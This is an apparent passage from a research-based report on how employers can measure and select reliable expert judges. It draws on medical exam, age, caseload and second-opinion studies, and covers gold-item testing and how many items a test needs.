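If a second judgment costs $50, an error costs $1,000 and the second judge corrects half of all errors, an employer should send every case with more than a 10 percent chance of error to a second judge. The employer must estimate that chance from the expert's record, not their stated confidence. Cases in which an expert claims to be 95 percent sure need a second judge if the expert is right in only 85 percent of them. The estimated share of errors corrected should exclude mistakes that both experts make and be reduced to account for right answers that the second judge overturns.

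Measuring that record takes more scored judgments than most employers would expect. The table gives roughly how many are needed at one confidence level to estimate an expert's accuracy at that level with 95 percent certainty.

| True accuracy at that level | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 140 |
| 80% | 60 | 250 |
| 70% | 80 | 320 |

An employer would need about 85 of an expert's "90 percent sure" judgments to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that such judgments are right only 80 percent of the time. If the expert is that sure in only one case out of five, the employer would have to score over 400 cases. The judgments must also concern different cases, because 85 forecasts of one election can all be wrong together. Ten judgments from each of 100 experts would show how the group's confidence relates to its accuracy, but very little about any one expert.

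Most employers will therefore have to start with a rule for the whole group and adjust it for individuals as their records grow. They should be careful about borrowing a rule from elsewhere. Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations to study their own record before making their forecasts more extreme. Employers should also be careful when the work changes, because a rule based on easy cases will lead them to trust experts too much on hard ones.

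Failure is easy to miss because the errors that matter most are in the cases nobody checks again. The employer should therefore keep sending a random sample of the confident cases to a second judge, or mix in items with known answers. If 60 randomly chosen confident cases contain no errors, the error rate among all such cases is probably below 5 percent. Several errors in the sample would mean that the threshold is too low or that confidence no longer tracks accuracy. If accuracy is about the same at every level of confidence, no threshold will help, and the employer should choose cases for a second judgment by type or at random instead.

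A sudden rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy is another warning sign. Once experts learn that admitting doubt leads to a review, some may start to overstate their certainty, especially if a review delays their pay. The Brier score penalizes this, because a wrong answer at 99 percent confidence adds 0.98 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.36 for a wrong answer at 60 percent.

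## Screening by credentials, exam scores and years of practice

Measuring one expert's accuracy can take hundreds of scored judgments. Employers usually start with information that is easier to collect, such as exam results, supervisors' ratings and the length of a career. If every applicant holds the licence, these signals are useful only if they help distinguish good licence holders from weak ones.

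### Exam scores and supervisors' ratings

The most direct evidence comes from American hospitals. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, physicians who specialise in treating people admitted to hospital. They linked the physicians' certification exam scores to the outcomes of 455,120 hospitalizations of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and compared physicians within the same hospital.

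Patients whose physician had scored in the top quarter were 8.0 percent less likely (plausible range 3.1 to 13.0 percent) to die within seven days than patients of physicians in the bottom quarter. Because 3.5 percent of all patients died within seven days, the difference is about three deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. It was still about three per 1,000 after 30 days, which suggests that the high scorers' patients did not simply die a little later.

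Supervisors had also rated these physicians at the end of their training, and the ratings predicted neither deaths nor readmissions. However, the data are compatible with anything from 5.2 percent lower to 10.6 percent higher mortality among patients of highly rated physicians, and the lower end of that range overlaps with the range for the exam. The contrast between the exam and the ratings is therefore less sharp than Gray suggested. He works for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which runs the exam, and in ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), he took the results as support for standardised exams over subjective ratings.

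*Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that ratings of trainees' professionalism and communication predicted how patients later described them. An employer assessing a doctor's bedside manner might therefore learn more from these ratings than from exam scores.

ABIM now also offers certified physicians a continuing test of up to 30 open-book questions every quarter. ABIM (2025) describes a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists in which patients of physicians who scored in the top quarter on this test had 8 percent lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. But the researchers compared the scores with outcomes for patients treated in the two years before the test. The study therefore shows that knowledge is associated with good outcomes, but not how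 well a score predicts later work, which is what an employer needs to know.

Physicians' decisions affect which tests patients get more directly than whether patients die. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) reports a study of 7,089 internists and 25 services that seldom help patients. Physicians in the bottom quarter on ABIM's continuing certification test provided at least one of these services to 31.0 percent of their patients in a year, compared with 28.6 percent for physicians in the top quarter. The gap is in the expected direction but small.

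### How strong the link is

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied the US medical licensing exam using data on 150,907 patients, 1,744 physicians and 170 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Patients whose physicians scored one standard deviation higher had 6 percent lower odds of dying in hospital. Differences between physicians accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for about 12 percent.

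These results allow a rough estimate of the correlation between exam scores and physicians' results. The model measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of death. Before adjustment for patients' characteristics, physicians' average risks had a variance of 0.19 on that scale, which is a standard deviation of about 0.44. A score one standard deviation higher went with a risk 0.07 lower, so:

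correlation ≈ 0.07 / 0.44 ≈ 0.16

That is weak, though it may understate how well the exam predicts a physician's own judgment. The differences between physicians partly reflect differences in their patients and colleagues that the study could not measure.

The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club*, a blog post on medical testing, criticises an earlier study of the same Pennsylvania records. It objects that the researchers had ties to the National Board of Medical Examiners, that examinees' fees paid for the study, and that nobody outside the board could repeat the analysis because only the board had the scores. It also argues that high scorers get into better training programmes, which may be why their patients do better.

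The objection about training would matter to a medical school that hoped to improve care by coaching students for the exam. It matters less to an employer, who can still use the score to predict good work even if the score only reflects good training. The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. It also applies to ABIM's research, and Abulela and colleagues carried out their study within the National Board of Medical Examiners.

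The blog's most serious complaint is that a hospital patient has many doctors, so researchers can't credit the outcome to one of them. In a large study of hospitalists' ages, described below, the physician assigned responsibility for each admission accounted for an average of only 51 percent of the spending on doctors' services. But mixing in other doctors' work would usually weaken the link between one doctor's score and the outcome, so this problem is a poor explanation for why a link appears.

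The evidence is thinner outside medicine. *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Robert Anderson and Derek Muller, 2019) found that California lawyers with weaker bar exam results were more likely to face professional discipline later. Its measures had only modest predictive power, and the public data it used were incomplete. Discipline is also a poor measure of judgment, because lawyers can lose their licences for taking clients' money however good their legal advice is, and decades of bad advice may never lead to a complaint.

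### Years of practice

Many employers treat a long career as a sign of good judgment. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 sets of results on how physicians' knowledge or quality of care changed with age or years in practice.

| Result with more years in practice | Sets of results |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 |
| Worse on some outcomes, no link on others | 13 |
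| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No link | 13 |
| Better on some outcomes, no link on others | 1 |
| Better on every outcome | 1 |

All 12 studies of knowledge in the review found that physicians with longer careers knew less. In one of them, physicians under 40 were more likely to know which treatments help people survive a heart attack, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited. Many of the other studies checked whether physicians followed current guidelines, which recent graduates had probably learned in training. The review is therefore better evidence that knowledge goes out of date than that judgment declines. It also gave every study equal weight, regardless of size.

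In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) analysed 736,537 admissions under 18,854 hospitalists. Hospitalists work in scheduled shifts, so a patient's doctor depends largely on when the patient arrives. Within the same hospital, 10.8 percent of patients died within 30 days if their physician was under 40, and 12.1 percent if the physician was 60 or older.

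The link between physicians' age and patient deaths disappeared among physicians who handled more than about 200 admissions a year. Among those with fewer than 90, a patient's odds of death rose 19 percent with every ten years of the physician's age. Tsugawa suggests in Harvard Medical School's *Study links physician age patient mortality risk* that clinical skill may start to decline after residency, when physicians see fewer cases. Hospitals may also give fewer shifts to older physicians whose work has slipped. In either case, an employer would learn more from a physician's current caseload than from her graduation date.

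Experience may help more in surgery. Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 14 studies of surgeons and found that patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality, although many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* found 14 percent higher mortality among patients of old surgeons than among patients of middle-aged ones. Both findings could be true if surgeons do their best work in the middle of their careers, because the studies in the review used cut-offs for "older" that ranged from 45 to 65.

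### Experience and caseload among mammogram readers

Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave the same 200 mammograms to 28 radiologists in Spain. Thirty of the women had cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 63 to 97 percent and specificity from 34 to 85 percent.

Seven of the 28 readers did not read mammograms routinely. They caught about the same share of cancers as the other 21 (84 percent versus 85 percent) but raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 56 percent versus 66 percent. Among the 21 routine readers, neither years of reading mammograms nor annual caseload predicted sensitivity or specificity.

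Caseload may still matter. The routine readers averaged 5,773 mammograms a year, and the least busy read 1,890. An earlier study, cited by Molins and colleagues, found better cancer detection among readers who read at least 2,500 a year. Practice may help up to somewhere near that level and add little beyond it. Other research on mammogram volume is mixed, but among the pathologists and chest radiologists described earlier, those with higher caseloads had better results.

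The radiologists' age appeared to affect their threshold for suspecting cancer rather than their skill. Those over 45 caught 81 percent of cancers and cleared 68 percent of healthy women, while the younger ones caught 90 percent and cleared 58 percent. When Molins and colleagues weighted missed cancers and false alarms equally and adjusted for other factors, the two age groups were equally accurate.

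Research experience can have a similar effect on physicians who read scientific papers. In *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, physicians who had led research projects were better at noticing exaggerated claims, but they were also too critical of abstracts that exaggerated nothing. A test with only exaggerated abstracts would have made them look more skilled than they were.

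### When experience builds skill

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein (2009) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick judgments were often good, and Kahneman had studied experts whose confident judgments were often wrong. They agreed that experience produces skilled intuition only under two conditions.

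Practice leads to skilled judgment under two conditions. The first is a regular environment, in which the signs an expert can observe have a stable relation to what happens next. The environment can involve chance, as in poker, where players can't know the next card but the odds are stable enough to learn. The second is an opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Long-range political forecasting fails the first, which fits Tetlock's finding that experts with more years of experience forecast no better.

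The same job can give experts timely feedback on one kind of error but not on another. If a radiologist calls a healthy woman back for more tests, the results can show within weeks that it was a false alarm. If the radiologist misses a cancer, it may stay undetected until the next screening two years later, and a colleague may then find it. Practice should therefore do more to reduce false alarms than to reduce missed cancers.

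Molins and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Routine readers had better specificity than the others but no better sensitivity. Among routine readers, those who followed up the women they had called back also had higher specificity but the same sensitivity. Only three of the 21 did not follow up, so the second comparison is weak evidence.

Employers can check whether an applicant's past work met the two conditions before they give weight to years of practice. A surgeon often learns within hours that a patient is bleeding. A peer reviewer seldom learns whether the paper she rejected was right, and a psychiatrist who grades AI replies to invented patients can never find out whether the advice would have helped. Twenty years of such work may have given either of them firm habits without improving their accuracy.

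### What a weak signal is worth

Suppose that exam scores and accuracy both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. An employer hires only from the half of applicants with the higher scores. The share of them who are also in the better half by accuracy is:

share above median accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation | Share of top scorers above median accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.16 | 55% |
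| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

The second row uses the estimate from the Pennsylvania data. Even with a correlation of 0.5, a third of the people who pass the screen are less accurate than the typical applicant.

Most employers have a higher bar than the median. In the earlier estimate from the breast biopsy study, about 20 percent of pathologists would reach 80 percent agreement with the panel. If 20 percent of applicants meet the bar, the same assumptions give these results:

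| Screen | Correlation | Share of those kept who meet the bar | Share of reliable applicants kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20% | 100% |
| Top half by score | 0.3 | 27% | 67% |
| Top quarter by score | 0.3 | 32% | 40% |
| Top half by score | 0.5 | 31% | 78% |
| Top quarter by score | 0.5 | 41% | 51% |

When exam scores correlate at 0.3 with judgment quality, most people in the top quarter of scores still fall short of the standard, and selecting only that quarter would reject 60 percent of those who meet it. An exam with that correlation can't replace a test on cases with known answers.

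Screening applicants by exam score can reduce the cost of testing them for reliability. An employer who needs 20 reliable people would have to test about 100 unscreened applicants, but only about 75 from the top half by score or 63 from the top quarter. If each test takes a day of an expert's paid time, testing only the top quarter saves about 37 days, but it requires about 250 applicants instead of 100. A strict screen therefore makes sense when applicants are plentiful and tests are expensive. It is a mistake in a small specialty where the employer needs every reliable person.

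Combining weak signals helps if they carry different information. If two uncorrelated signals each have a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy, their sum has a correlation of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. Two exams would usually give a smaller gain, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* found that, in family medicine, licensing exam scores predicted later exam scores but not supervisors' ratings. A supervisor's rating may therefore be a better second signal than another exam, but only if it predicts accuracy on the task.

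Requiring long experience can make selection worse. In one study of 289 internists, included in Choudhry and colleagues' review, years since certification correlated at −0.3 with scores on exam questions. At that correlation, only about 40 percent of the more experienced half would score above the median. For a task that depends on current medical knowledge, an employer who required more years than average would do worse than one who chose at random.

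### The value of the credential itself

These results don't show that the licence is worthless, because everyone in the studies had already qualified. People who fail to qualify rarely get to treat patients, and excluding them lowers the correlation. Suppose exam scores have a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy among everyone who might take the exam, and only the top tenth pass. The scores of those who pass lie close together, so the correlation among them falls to about 0.3. An employer who concluded from the 0.3 that the exam hardly mattered would be ignoring the 90 percent of people it had already kept out.

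Likewise, extra years of experience made no difference among Tetlock's experts, who still far outperformed undergraduates.

Some studies compare physicians who hold a specialist certificate with physicians who don't. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* summarises three such studies of heart attacks. In two of them, certified physicians' patients were less likely to die. In the third, which covered 101,251 Medicare patients, certified physicians gave the recommended care more often, but their patients had no better mortality. The uncertified physicians were still doctors, so these studies measure what a second credential adds.

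An employer could measure what the first credential adds by giving the same gold items to people with and without it. For example, medical students, nurses and retired physicians who no longer hold a licence could take a test meant for licensed physicians. If hardly any of them passed, the employer could keep the requirement and save the cost of testing applicants without a licence. If many passed, counting only licence holders would leave out people who could do the work.

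## Checking accuracy outside an expert's subspecialty

Experts are usually qualified to judge more kinds of case than they regularly see. A pathologist who mostly reads breast biopsies may also diagnose lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, and a computer scientist who studies databases may grade an AI system's report on robotics. Employers need to know how much accuracy falls when experts judge cases just outside their specialty. Hospitals have the best records of this because many ask a specialist to reread the scans and slides of patients who arrive from elsewhere.

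### How often specialists change a diagnosis

Pathologists at Johns Hopkins reviewed 6,171 diagnoses made elsewhere for *Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) and changed 86 of them (1.4 percent) in ways that would greatly alter the patient's treatment or outlook. The rate of such changes was 9.5 percent for the membranes that line the chest and abdomen, 5.1 percent for the female reproductive tract, 0.6 percent for the lung and zero for endocrine tissue. *Assessing the value of second opinion pathology review*, which used a broader definition of a major change, found a rate of 8.8 percent for endocrine tissue. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another's list of organs where diagnoses most often need major changes.

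Specialists change far more diagnoses of some difficult cancers. In France, experts have reviewed most new lymphomas since 2010. They changed almost 20 percent of the diagnoses, and for 17.4 percent of patients the change could affect care, according to Laurent, Gaulard and Brousset (2017), in *Expert central review in lymphoma diagnosis. Is there a need?* *The Impact of Expert Pathology Review and Molecular Diagnostics* reports that Greek experts changed 30.3 percent of diagnoses of sarcomas, which are rare cancers of bone and soft tissue, and that this altered treatment in 13.4 percent of cases. *Epidemiological evaluation of concordance between initial diagnosis and central pathology review* found that experts in a French region fully agreed with only 54 percent of initial sarcoma diagnoses, and that the type of laboratory made no apparent difference.

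Some of these changes reflect better equipment rather than better judgment. Laurent and colleagues note that diagnosing lymphoma requires many tests that routine laboratories lack, and that some pathologists saved time by sending cases on after minimal testing. To measure judgment alone, a study would have to give generalists and specialists the same information.

### How often the specialist proves right

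A changed diagnosis may also be a new mistake. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review*, warn that studies of specialist rereading often use the specialist's own report as the reference standard. Some researchers have instead compared both reports with a later diagnosis, usually from a biopsy or surgery. Their results allow a rough estimate of the fall in accuracy. When the two readers agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements matter:

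fall in accuracy = share of cases changed × (share of changes where the specialist was right − share where the first reader was right)

The table applies this to brain and spine scans from a study that Geijer and Geijer describe, to scans of bones, joints and muscles from *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016), and to children's scans from *Second opinion interpretations by specialty radiologists at a pediatric hospital* (2012).

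| Scans | Reports with an important change | Specialist right, where checked | Implied fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain and spine | 7.7% | 84% | 5 to 6 points |
| Bones, joints and muscles | 26.2% | 82% | 17 to 21 points |
| Children | 21.7% | 90% | 17 to 20 points |

The lower figure in each range applies if the first reader was right whenever the specialist was wrong, and the higher figure applies if the first reader was also wrong in all those cases.

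These estimates are probably too high for ordinary work. Doctors tend to refer difficult cases, and the specialist may know more about the patient by then. Researchers could also check only some of the changes. In the study of bones, joints and muscles, for example, they checked 407 of 610. If a specialist wrongly reports that a scan is normal, the patient may never have the biopsy that would reveal the mistake. Even so, specialists were right in most of the checked disagreements in every study. *Second image interpretations change patient management* (Yee, 2018) reports a similar result from an analysis of 29 studies, where the second reading was accurate in 90.5 percent of disagreements.

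Specialists also disagree with one another, so the rate at which they disagree with generalists should be compared with the rate among themselves. In one study that Geijer and Geijer include, neuroradiologists reread 1,000 scans that colleagues in the same department had already reported, and found important differences in 2 percent. That is well below the 7.7 percent above, although the cases were different. In another, radiologists rereading emergency body scans found major errors in 4.4 percent of cases if abdominal imaging was their main field and in 2.0 percent if it was a secondary one. The less specialised radiologists may have missed errors that the specialists would have caught.

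For some tasks, working outside a subspecialty seems to make almost no difference to accuracy. Neuroradiologists who reread 1,081 emergency head scans found only four important errors in the general radiologists' readings. General radiologists may do well because they read such scans often. But many emergency head scans are normal, so a low overall error rate could hide a higher one on difficult scans.

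### Judging research answers near and far from home

GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of graduate-level science questions that were meant to be answerable by specialists but not by skilled outsiders, even with a web search. To test this, GPQA had people with doctoral-level training answer questions in their own field and in other fields. Because the questions were chosen to be hard for outsiders, the gap between the two groups is weak evidence about ordinary questions in the same subjects. Outsiders can now also ask an AI system for help, but they may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

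Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied how an evaluator's distance from the topic affects evaluation. Four computer scientists each compared AI-written reports on five existing questions in or near their field. The same four and a mathematician then each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and compared reports answering them. A language model also scored all the reports.

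The experts' overall preferences matched the model's scores in 65.0 percent of comparisons on the existing questions and 57.3 percent on their own questions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI judges can stand in for someone who knows the general area but not for someone who knows the exact topic. The evidence for this is thin, because a gap of 7.7 points could easily be due to chance with only 60 and 75 comparisons, and one of the systems that wrote the reports changed between the two rounds. On the narrower question of whether each passage was relevant, the experts agreed with the model more often on their own topics (54.7 percent) than on the existing questions (43.3 percent).

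In a follow-up, the researchers showed experts the AI model's explanation for passages where the expert and the model had disagreed about relevance. Experts insisted on their own answer 15 to 17 percent of the time in both rounds. In the remaining cases, they adopted the model's answer more often on topics near their field than on their own topics, where they more often called the disagreement a matter of taste.

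Nobody knows who was right about those passages, so the extra deference may have been sensible. But because of that deference, agreement between an AI judge and a near-expert is weak evidence that either is correct, at least if the expert has seen the judge's reasons. Planting factual errors in the reports would show whether experts closer to the topic catch more of them.

### Success on one case and the next

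To find a method of reasoning that made experts good, researchers in the 1970s, including Arthur Elstein, watched physicians and students diagnose simulated patients while thinking aloud. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, experts and students used the same method of forming a few hypotheses early and then testing them, but the experts' hypotheses were better. Performance on one case also did not predict performance on another, a finding now known as case specificity.

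Correlations between performance on different cases are typically 0.1 to 0.3, according to *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*. Under the bell-curve formula in the previous section, only 53 to 60 percent of physicians who beat the median on one case would beat it on the next. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Norman and colleagues' study of 6,342 medical students, in which about 80 percent of the error in scores arose at the level of individual test items, so a student's mark depended heavily on which questions came up.

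This inconsistency supports testing experts on the exact task they will do, but it doesn't prove that skill doesn't extend beyond a subspecialty. *Clinical Reasoning* reports little consistency even between problems with the same diagnosis, so some of the inconsistency occurs within a field. Some of it is also luck, because one case is a very short test.

An employer can separate the two by comparing correlations within and between subfields. If experts take n cases in each of two subfields, their average scores should correlate at:

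n × correlation between subfields / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation within a subfield)

Suppose experts' scores on any two cases correlate at 0.2, whether or not the cases come from the same subfield. Average scores on ten cases from each of two subfields would then correlate at 0.71, so an expert's average in one would be useful for predicting their average in the other. If scores correlate at 0.3 within a subfield but only 0.1 between subfields, the averages would correlate at 0.27, and an employer would need to test each subfield separately.

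### Why specialisation sometimes adds little

Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench physicians disagreed with their colleagues about as often inside their specialty as outside it. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions the physician had graded, and on average only 42 percent of those questions belonged to the guessed specialty. They acknowledge that this test could have missed a real effect. The test also measured disagreement rather than accuracy.

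Tetlock's comparison is harder to dismiss, because he scored his experts against real events and they did no better in their own field than outside it. One possible explanation is that radiologists and pathologists rely on trained perception, while political forecasters rely on general reasoning. *Virtual patients in the acquisition of clinical reasoning skills* explains that experienced physicians diagnose routine cases largely by matching them to earlier ones. Someone who has seen few lymphomas has few earlier cases to compare with a new one.

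But perception can't be the whole explanation. In the study of bones, joints and muscles, most disagreements were about what an abnormality meant, not whether it was there. In the brain and spine study, however, two thirds of the important differences were about detection, according to *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations*. Specialists seem to have an advantage in both detection and interpretation.

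Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning explain more. The French lymphoma reviewers each report more than 200 cases a year, in a field where laboratory tests can correct a wrong first impression. A specialist in one country's politics sees few comparable crises and waits years to learn how each ends. If this is right, an employer should expect accuracy to fall sharply outside a subspecialty when its specialists get frequent practice with feedback and experts in neighbouring fields don't. The fall should be small when both groups get such practice or neither does.

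### Finding where accuracy drops

An employer should first define the subfield as a list of cases and decisions. "Pathology" is too broad, and "oncology experience" describes a career rather than a task. A usable description might be "naming the type of lymphoma from a biopsy, given the standard stains and the patient's history." The employer should then list related kinds of cases that the same people might receive, such as leukaemias and sarcomas.

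Next, the employer can mix gold items from the subfield and its neighbours in one test, without labelling them. A lower score on the neighbouring items may only mean those items are harder. To check this, the employer can give the whole test to specialists in the neighbouring field too, as in this invented example.

| | Lymphoma items | Sarcoma items |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma specialists | 90% | 68% |
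| Sarcoma specialists | 72% | 86% |

Each group does worse outside its own field, by 22 points for the lymphoma specialists and 14 for the sarcoma specialists. If both groups lose equally from leaving their field, that loss is the average, 18 points. The sarcoma items would then be 4 points harder, which adds to the lymphoma specialists' drop and reduces the sarcoma specialists' drop.

The boundary should depend on the accuracy the task requires as well as on the size of the drop. If the task requires 80 percent and the lymphoma specialists score 88 percent on leukaemias, they can take those cases but not the sarcomas. These scores are group averages, and some individuals will have a wider range than their colleagues. The next section covers how many items it takes to identify them.

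Experts taking the test should also say which cases they would refer to someone else. In France, the lymphoma reviewers changed far fewer diagnoses when the first pathologist had sent a formal diagnosis rather than a provisional one, so the pathologists had some idea of their own limits. Experts who refer most of the cases they would get wrong can work near the boundary of their subspecialty.

A narrow boundary costs money and excludes people who could do the work. At the Johns Hopkins rates, a specialist would reread about 170 lung cases to change one diagnosis, but only about 11 cases from the membranes of the chest and abdomen. The French network reviewed 42,145 samples in four years, according to *Impact of Expert Pathologic Review of Lymphoma Diagnosis*, and the government pays about €450,000 a year for it. If that funding covers the full cost, review costs about €43 a sample, or €250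 for each change that could affect a patient's care. That cost is easy to justify for lymphoma, but at the 0.6 percent rate for lung cases, each change would cost about €7,000.

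## Testing each expert with known answers and latent-class models

Exam scores and experience predict accuracy only weakly, so an employer has to test each person on the task itself. The most direct test uses gold items, which are items with known answers. When these are scarce, latent-class models can partly substitute for them by estimating each person's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several people.

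The United States runs a large gold-item test of credentialed experts. Staff who read Pap tests, which look for early signs of cervical cancer, must regularly judge ten slides in two hours. According to *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* from CMS, the federal agency that oversees the test, 8,535 people took it in 2025. The programme's history illustrates most of the difficulties an employer will meet.

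### Finding gold items and checking their answers

The safest test items have answers that don't depend on opinion, such as a biopsy with a diagnosis that surgery later confirmed, a forecasting question whose outcome is now known, or a program with a planted defect. If an employer has to rely on a panel for the answers, the panelists should answer separately before they confer. Even then, the employer should try the items on other qualified people before using them to pass or fail anyone.

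*Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (2006) describes a trial of slides with known answers. Three experienced pathologists and the laboratory that supplied the slide had agreed on each answer, and tissue samples had confirmed the precancerous changes. Practising readers then judged the slides. A slide passed only if at least 20 people read it and at least 90 percent of them put it in the right broad group, among other conditions. Among slides showing mild abnormalities, 32 percent of conventional smears and 16 percent of a newer type failed. More than half of the slides that the experts had called unreadable also failed.

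The associations that published the commentary represent people who have to take the test, and they urged the government to suspend the programme, so they had a reason to stress the flaws. Their argument for trying out slides first is still sound. Readers gave the expected answer 67 percent of the time on one mildly abnormal slide and over 90 percent of the time on two others with the same diagnosis, so a candidate given the first slide would have faced a harder test than one given either of the others.

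But throwing out every slide that many readers miss removes the slides that best separate excellent readers from ordinary ones, as well as any on which most of the profession makes the same mistake. If surgery or other independent evidence supports the answer for a hard slide, the employer should keep it and show it to every candidate.

Even a small share of wrong gold answers can make raters much harder to tell apart. If a random 10 percent of the answers to a set of yes-or-no items are wrong, a rater who is right 90 percent of the time will score 82 percent on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and one who is right 80 percent of the time will score 74 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the number of items needed to tell the two raters apart more than doubles.

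Wrong gold answers do more damage if they reflect a common misconception. Suppose ten of 100 items have such answers. An expert who is right on 90 items, including those ten, gets credit for 80. Another who is right on only 80, and shares the misconception on all ten, gets credit for 90. An employer can look for such items by checking which ones the highest scorers miss more often than the lowest scorers do. Auditors have found errors in benchmark answer keys, so this check belongs in every round of testing.

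Test items also need to cover the range of questions in the job, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises. For yes-or-no judgments, the test should include enough positive and negative cases to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately.

### Hiding the items among real work

People often take more care when they know they are being tested. In one comparison, most American drug-testing laboratories did acceptably on samples sent as official test samples, but many did poorly on identical samples disguised as patients' specimens. CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* accordingly tells laboratories to process test samples in the same way, and the same number of times, as patients' samples, but this rule is hard to enforce when everyone can see which samples are the test.

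An employer can avoid the problem by slipping gold items into ordinary work in the same format. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* with 90 online workers who chose the better of two AI replies. Some workers got gold items that looked like the rest of the job, and others got obvious checks, such as an instruction to pick the first option. The disguised items better separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones. The workers were not credentialed experts, and the researchers mainly wanted to measure effort.

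They suggest using as test items the pairs on which an AI model trained to predict human preferences is most certain, after experts check the selection. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the human choice more than 90 percent of the time in the 10 percent of pairs where it was most certain. Such items should catch a grader who clicks at random, but they are too easy to show whether a careful physician can judge a difficult case.

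Raters can learn to recognise disguised test items if the pool is small. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers notice repeated gold items and flag them. Suppose a rater who is right 70 percent of the time must get eight of ten items right to pass. If she recognises three and looks up the answers, she needs only five of the other seven, and her chance of passing rises from 38 to 65 percent. The employer should therefore retire items regularly and treat a sudden rise in scores on old items, but not on new ones, as a sign that answers have leaked.

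Liu, Cai and colleagues also show that when passing earns a bonus, a worker who is comfortably above the pass mark can ease off until passing is only fairly likely. If effort stayed the same, adding gold items would quickly make the result almost certain. In their model, the remaining effect of luck instead falls roughly with 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so going from 10 to 100 items reduces it by a factor of only about 4.5.

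### How many items it takes

A short test can separate very good raters from very bad ones, but most hiring decisions involve smaller differences. If an employer wants to tell a rater with accuracy p1 from one with accuracy p2, and accepts a 5 percent chance of error each way, the approximate number of items is:

items = [1.645 × (√(p1(1 − p1)) + √(p2(1 − p2))) / (p1 − p2)]²

A test needs about 133 questions with known answers to distinguish an expert who is right 90 percent of the time from one who is right 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of misclassifying either. The pass mark would be about 114 right. The number of questions is the square of 1.645 × (0.3 + 0.4)/0.1, which is about 11.5. Here 1.645 is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which 5 percent of a bell curve lies, 0.3 and 0.4 are the standard deviations of the score on a single question at the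 two accuracies, and 0.1 is the difference between the accuracies.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Items for 5% error each way | Items for 10% error each way |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 39 | 24 |
| 90% and 80% | 133 | 81 |
| 90% and 85% | 468 | 284 |

A test of 133 items takes 11 hours at five minutes per item. At an hour per item, which is less than graders spent on an average GDPval comparison, it takes more than three working weeks, and testing 100 applicants would take 13,300 hours of paid expert time. Every applicant can take the same test, so preparing the items takes much less time, perhaps 400 hours if three panel members each spend an hour on every item.

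The employer can save time by stopping the test as soon as the result is clear. A standard method for distinguishing 90 percent accuracy from 80 percent starts the score at zero, adds 0.118 for each right answer and subtracts 0.693 for each wrong one. The applicant passes on reaching +2.94 and fails on reaching −2.94. An applicant who makes no mistakes passes after 25 items. On average, an applicant with 90 percent accuracy needs about 72 items and one with 80 percent accuracy needs about 60, while the error rates remain roughly 5 percent. Some applicants will need many more items, especially those whose accuracy lies between the two.

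A well-known rule of thumb gives much smaller numbers. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler show in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* that if each worker can answer 100 items, and gold items are the only basis for scoring workers, about ten of the 100 should be gold. In their simplest model, scoring each worker on k gold items multiplies the squared error of the combined answers by 1 + 1/k, so ten items bring that error within 10 percent of its minimum. But the rule is for combining many people's estimates, where mistakes about individual workers partly cancel. Ten items are far too few to certify one expert.

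### What passing a short test is worth

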